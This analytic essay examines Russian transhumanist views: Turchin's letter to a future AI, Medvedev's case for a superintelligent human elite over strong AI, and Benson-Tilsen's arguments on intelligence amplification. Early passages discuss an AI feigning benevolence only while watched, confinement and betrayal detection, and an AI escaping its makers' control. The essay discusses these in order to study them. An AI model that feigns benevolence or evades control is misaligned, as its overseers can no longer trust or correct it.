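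Turchin admitted that many of the roughly forty arguments are weak, but he relied on their number. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 33 per cent. But the arguments are not independent, because many of them require an AI that takes remote possibilities seriously. If the AI ignores such possibilities, those arguments all fail together.

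Turchin also distinguished sincere benevolence from benevolence for show, which ends when nobody is watching. He wanted the sincere kind, but a letter full of threats and incentives can at best produce benevolence for show. The "minimal benevolence" he described reflects transhumanist priorities, since it includes preventing human death and making a cure for ageing available. He called it the current world without its worst features.

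Turchin considered messages to AI the last line of defence, behind delaying AI, aligning it with human goals, catching it in a betrayal and confining it. He called alignment the main and most workable approach. He estimated that publishing his forty-page letter improved humanity's chances of survival by about 1 per cent. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the letter would save 80,000 lives in expectation. It could also do harm, for example by leading a well-behaved AI to serve imaginary simulators instead of its makers, so Turchin told any AI that knew itself to be benevolent to ignore it.

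### Medvedev's impatience with caution

Turchin signed the letter as a member of the Science for Life Extension foundation, not for the RTD. Medvedev likewise spoke for his company NanoLab, not the movement, in forum comments supporting fast work on nanotechnology. His tone was very different from Turchin's. He wrote that he was starting to think longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, might be a "cognitive cancer" consuming parts of effective altruism and transhumanism. He hoped, presumably as a joke, that well-meaning longtermists would not put him on a "kill list".

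Medvedev complained that studying the dangers in secret would do nothing for the billions who might benefit. This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts a technology's risks but not the lives it could save. But the case for caution does not depend on longtermism. A technology that might kill everyone threatens the same billions Medvedev wanted to help, and the calculation about delay above gives no weight to the far future.

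Yudkowsky's paper raises a more awkward objection. He wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because he expected it to help with nanotechnology's dangers, and he could not see how nanotechnology would help anyone make an AI Friendly. Tiny, powerful computers built with nanotechnology might make it easier to create any AI, including a hostile one. If molecular factories were already running, a hostile AI could use them immediately instead of waiting a week for a courier delivery.

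Medvedev, who had his own objections to building strong AI, could reply that the world may run out of resources before anyone makes an AI Friendly. He could also quote Yudkowsky, who thought it much easier for a small group to speed up a good technology than for anyone to slow down a dangerous one. But which technology should come first depends on how soon each danger is likely to arrive, and this argument can't settle the order because it includes no date for the resource collapse.

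## The case for amplifying human intelligence instead of building strong AI

In 2008 Pride and Medvedev expected amplified people and strong AI to merge, so they did not treat the two as rivals. Medvedev had changed his view by 2025. In *Humans First*, a talk to a Russian sociology conference on 27 March, Medvedev (2025) called amplifying natural intelligence an alternative to strong AI, and said that this was or ought to be Russia's national idea. He spoke as chief architect of his company NeyroKod, not on behalf of the RTD.

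He argued that adults keep developing, that some reach a far higher level of thinking than others, and that society forms around the people able to run it. He warned that AI could replace even those people, and that it would belong to American corporations. He concluded that Russia should find its best thinkers and make them superintelligent.

### The argument for an elite

Medvedev thought the law was obviously wrong to treat people as fully developed at 18. He relied on the psychologists Elliott Jaques and Robert Kegan. Jaques held that people plan further ahead as they get older and learn to handle more complicated things, from separate objects to combinations of them and eventually whole systems and universal concepts. A new shop assistant plans the day, while the head of a mining company may have to choose a site that will open in fifteen years. Kegan described a similar growth in social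 and emotional life, in which young people live by their wishes, later define themselves by their relations with others, and may finally see their own goals as part of a larger system.

Medvedev's political conclusion from this was that people often mistake serving immature wishes for "human-centredness". He asked his audience whether they wanted the human at the centre to be a weak one who needs care or a strong one who builds systems and could become superintelligent.

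Even if Jaques and Kegan were right, their theory would do little to support Medvedev's plan. His example of the highest kind of thinker is about 80 years old and, though wise, is not a superintelligence. A student of 25 who heard the talk will be only 40 in 2040. The plan needs some way to speed up development and then carry it beyond anything people reach naturally, and Medvedev gave none in the talk. The theory also lets whoever is in charge dismiss any objection as the view of someone less developed.

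Medvedev then listed four worries about AI. People were already discussing whether chatbots would make schoolchildren worse at thinking, and even more whether office workers would lose their jobs. Hardly anyone asked whether AI would replace members of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and people mentioned it replacing heads of state and corporations only in passing, as a joke. He expected the question of whether people or machines would win to be on the agenda in 10–15 years, that is, between 2035 and 2040.

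Medvedev gave no basis for these dates, and they look late compared with Vinge's prediction of greater-than-human minds by 2030. If Vinge was more accurate, Medvedev was right to be alarmed, but his plan is less likely to work because there is less time to train an elite than he allowed.

The subject of replacing leaders was not entirely neglected either. Artyukhov, Medvedev's fellow founder, had already written in 2018 about people handing over transport, energy and finance to a superintelligence. This would leave a president in office but with much less to decide.

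Medvedev said the elite must be cleverer than anyone before it because it is very hard to understand thinking while being merely human. Georg Cantor, Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel had tried, he said, and literally went mad. In his account, all seems well for ten years, then the researcher starts to see everything from many sides without being able to express it, and finally ends up in a psychiatric hospital or dies by suicide. His source was the 2007 BBC documentary *Dangerous Knowledge*.

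This is the weakest premise in the talk. Cantor did spend time in sanatoria, and Gödel starved himself for fear of poison. But Turing died two years after a British court convicted him over a homosexual relationship and he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison, which probably explains his death better than his mathematics does. Alonzo Church, who solved the same problem as Turing in the same year, lived to 92. Medvedev did not need the premise. He could have argued, plausibly, that nobody yet understands minds or societies well and that cleverer researchers would help. But a strong AI might help too, so he needed a separate reason to reject it.

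### Who would own strong AI

Medvedev favored amplifying human intelligence because of who would own strong AI. He admitted that creating superintelligent elites was risky and frightening, but thought it better than a strong AI that belonged to Meta, Google and Microsoft and worked for their goals.

An AI that obeys its owner poses a different danger from the uncontrolled AI described in the Yudkowsky paper that Turchin translated. If Google had a strong AI that did exactly what its managers wanted, the company might become richer than most states and hard to govern, but courts and tax inspectors would still know whom to pursue. They could do nothing against an AI that had escaped its makers' control, and such an AI would be just as dangerous if a ministry in Moscow had built it.

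If ownership is the problem, one obvious answer is a strong AI with a different owner, such as the Russian state or an international body, but Medvedev did not discuss this in the talk. His list of three owners left out OpenAI, Anthropic and every Chinese developer, though he may have meant the names only as examples.

A bigger gap is that an elite would not stop anybody from building strong AI. Medvedev mentioned Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which humanity has outlawed thinking machines, but he did not propose a ban, and Vinge thought that no law could stop strong AI. If Russia trained its elite and Google carried on, the world would have both an amplified elite and strong AI. Amplification is an alternative to strong AI only if the amplified people make it unnecessary or persuade everyone else to stop building it.

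### Earlier versions of the proposal

Medvedev cited two earlier texts in the talk. Augmentek, his project for developing thinking tools, issued the first, the "Manifesto of Intelligence Amplification", in 2022. He and M. A. Ivanchenko wrote the second, a paper already called "Humans First", for the First Eurasian Philosophical Congress in Moscow in February 2024. Its subtitle presented the artificial amplification of human intelligence as an alternative to strong AI and as the basis for a "national ideology of development".

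The subtitle suited the congress, whose programme included panels on the "Russian idea", on traditional values against neoliberal ethics, and on thinking and new technologies, including AI and gene editing. By March 2025 the subtitle had changed, and the project was now to create "a superintelligent elite as the basis for a new society". The change is weak evidence that the elite became more prominent between the two versions.

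Medvedev still appealed to the state, quoting Article 7 of the Russian constitution, under which social policy should provide for a decent life and free development. He pointed out that the president had ordered a strategy session on AI by November 2025, while no country had anything similar for human thinking. He wanted an urgent project to fill the gap, and warned that a step this "bold and wild" could get people dismissed or an institution closed.

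### NeyroKod and Language 2.0

Medvedev named no method of amplification in *Humans First*, but he had been working on one for over a decade. His NeyroKod software is for thinking about complicated problems and is modeled on the work of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer best known for the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart published a report on augmenting the human intellect. According to a blog post on Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology site, he thought a computer's main task was to strengthen people's minds, not replace them, and saw it as a means of collective thinking.

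According to the Lifeboat Foundation, NeyroKod fits the way people think and work, whereas other software fits the way they print or present results. A word processor, for example, imitates a sheet of paper, which is fine for a letter but awkward for a problem whose parts all affect one another.

NeyroKod is also meant to implement what Medvedev calls Language 2.0. He thinks human intelligence rests on structures that began as mental models, then took the form of language and can now exist in computers. Ordinary languages are linear because words follow one another. A non-linear language would show the relations between many things at once, and Medvedev hopes specialists from different fields could use it to describe the world's crises together. The Lifeboat Foundation compares this to the alien language in the film *Arrival* and says real examples are almost non-existent, but engineers have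 used circuit diagrams for well over a century, and a musical score shows what a whole orchestra plays at the same moment. These notations help people think, but each works in only one field, while Medvedev's hope depends on a single notation that works in all of them.

Medvedev described the working method in *Системное моделирование целевой системы* ("System Modelling of the Target System", 2024). A group identifies the relevant elements of a problem, works out which causes which, combines them into one model and only then chooses a strategy.

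Suppose a city wants to plan for a complete switch to electric cars. The group writes down motors, batteries, charging points, the power grid, garages, fuel tax, road repairs and so on, then draws the links between them. Electric motors have fewer parts, so garages lose work. Drivers stop buying petrol, so fuel tax revenue falls. The city may then have less money for roads just as heavier cars begin to wear them out faster. An ordinary report might cover the motor in chapter 2 and the road budget in chapter 9, and few readers would connect them. On the diagram they are a few arrows apart, so the city can look for a new source of money before the fuel tax revenue runs out.

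The method also reflects Medvedev's distrust of extrapolation. He once thought that a "technology tree", like the one in the computer game *Civilization*, was enough for planning, and presented the idea as a student in 2002. He later decided that such trees capture steady improvement but miss changes of design. A chart of battery capacity would show cars going further each year, but not that designers can put an electric motor in or next to each wheel and then rearrange the rest of the car. Medvedev said that simple extrapolation misses 90 per cent of innovation, but did not explain the figure.

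He trains people to do this work in NeyroDesant, a programme that began in 2019, where they learn to combine 300–400 elements in one model. His students have mapped climate change, and Augmentek drew a diagram for the Russian bank Absolut-Bank of how an organisation could amplify its intelligence. Medvedev wrote that any group can do most of the work, but that a systems analyst or "system architect" has to do the final assembly. This is plausible, since 400 elements have 79,800 possible pairs and someone has to judge which of them matter. The quality of the model therefore depends heavily on one person who is already good at this.

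Medvedev thought there was reason to believe the approach was fairly universal, but he reported no measured effect on anyone's thinking, either in this paper or in *Humans First*. Neither the Lifeboat Foundation nor OpenExO mentions one, though both had good reason to advertise it. A simple test would give forty teams the same planning problem, half using NeyroKod and half using a whiteboard and sticky notes, and have judges score the plans without knowing which tool each team had used. The NeyroKod teams might well produce better plans, but even a team that planned a city's transport 20 per cent better would be a long way from superintelligence, and Medvedev's case against strong AI needs something much closer to it.

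### Who would be amplified

OpenExO lists making immortality "available to all humans" among Medvedev's goals, but he did not promise the same for superintelligence. In *Humans First* he said that anyone could turn out to be one of the people around whom society forms, but that his project would select those with high ability. He was glad that Russian culture had no strong taboo on recognising that people differ. A year earlier he had written that a "powerful strategist" should stand above all technical progress, though this could be an organisation or a network rather than one person.

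So the plan risks creating a small group with far more power than everyone else, which is what Medvedev feared from the corporations. He did not say who would choose the group's members or who could remove them. If a government chose them, it would be tempted to favor loyalty over talent. *Dune* is an awkward precedent because its ban on thinking machines leaves a feudal empire in which noble houses employ people trained as human computers.

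In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025), a supporter of human intelligence amplification (HIA), describes two ways restricted access can go wrong. A minority with bad aims may capture the technology, or the people who have it may change once they no longer have to answer to anyone. Wide access would instead strengthen the majority that keeps such people in check. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* likewise wanted the technology open to everyone by default, whatever their class or country, to prevent "unbridgeable inequalities". The commenter considered amplification only a "secondary strategy", worth some money as a hedge.

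Medvedev could fairly answer that a human elite is still safer than a machine, because its members have bodies and families, cannot copy themselves overnight, and grow old. But he was also working for human immortality, which would weaken the last of these safeguards. Many dictatorships have ended only when the dictator died, and a superintelligent elite with access to immortality might never have to give up power.

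### Whether amplified people would build strong AI sooner

People with amplified intelligence might also build the strong AI that Medvedev wanted to avoid. Many of the best programmers already work on AI, and there is no obvious reason why amplified programmers would all choose other work. Benson-Tilsen, who believes that strong AI would kill everyone under present conditions, calls this objection valid but thinks amplification would reduce the danger overall.

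One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments is a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people stupider would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so more intelligence probably helps. The test is a useful check on status quo bias, but it does not settle much, because stupider people would also slow AI research, and the dispute is about whether that benefit would outweigh the loss of safety research.

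A better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is similar, and harder because people cannot learn from a first failure that kills them. Builders of more powerful AI can keep trying until something works, but making it safe takes more thought because it has to be right in advance.

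The case for amplification depends on how much it would speed up AI research and safety research. Suppose that strong AI is 15 years away and a reliable way to make it safe is 20. If amplified researchers double the speed of both, the times fall to 7.5 and 10 years, and strong AI still comes first. If they double the speed of safety research but make AI research only a quarter faster, safety takes 10 years and strong AI takes 12, so safety comes first. The second case is plausible because building stronger AI takes chips and electricity as well as ideas, and greater intelligence alone cannot supply them. But amplified researchers could also find ways to build the same AI with fewer chips, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

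Benson-Tilsen also expects cleverer researchers to see the danger for themselves. Today someone building AI can dismiss a worried outsider as ignorant of the technology. That would be harder if many obviously smarter and better-informed people all said the work must not go ahead. One of the main reasons people give for wanting AGI is that it would cure diseases, and they might need it less if millions of human geniuses were already doing so. Benson-Tilsen admits that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them.

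These last two arguments support amplifying intelligence on a large scale much better than they support amplifying only Medvedev's elite. A few hundred superintelligent Russians would not be a worldwide majority that could shame researchers in California into stopping, and a government that had paid for their amplification might well ask them to build a strong AI of its own.

Benson-Tilsen relies partly on the authority of Yudkowsky, who has suggested amplification as a main way out, so that very clever people can solve the problem of AI's goals. But that suggestion assumes someone has already delayed AGI for a while. Medvedev proposed no delay, so his elite would have to become superintelligent while the companies he feared kept working on AI.
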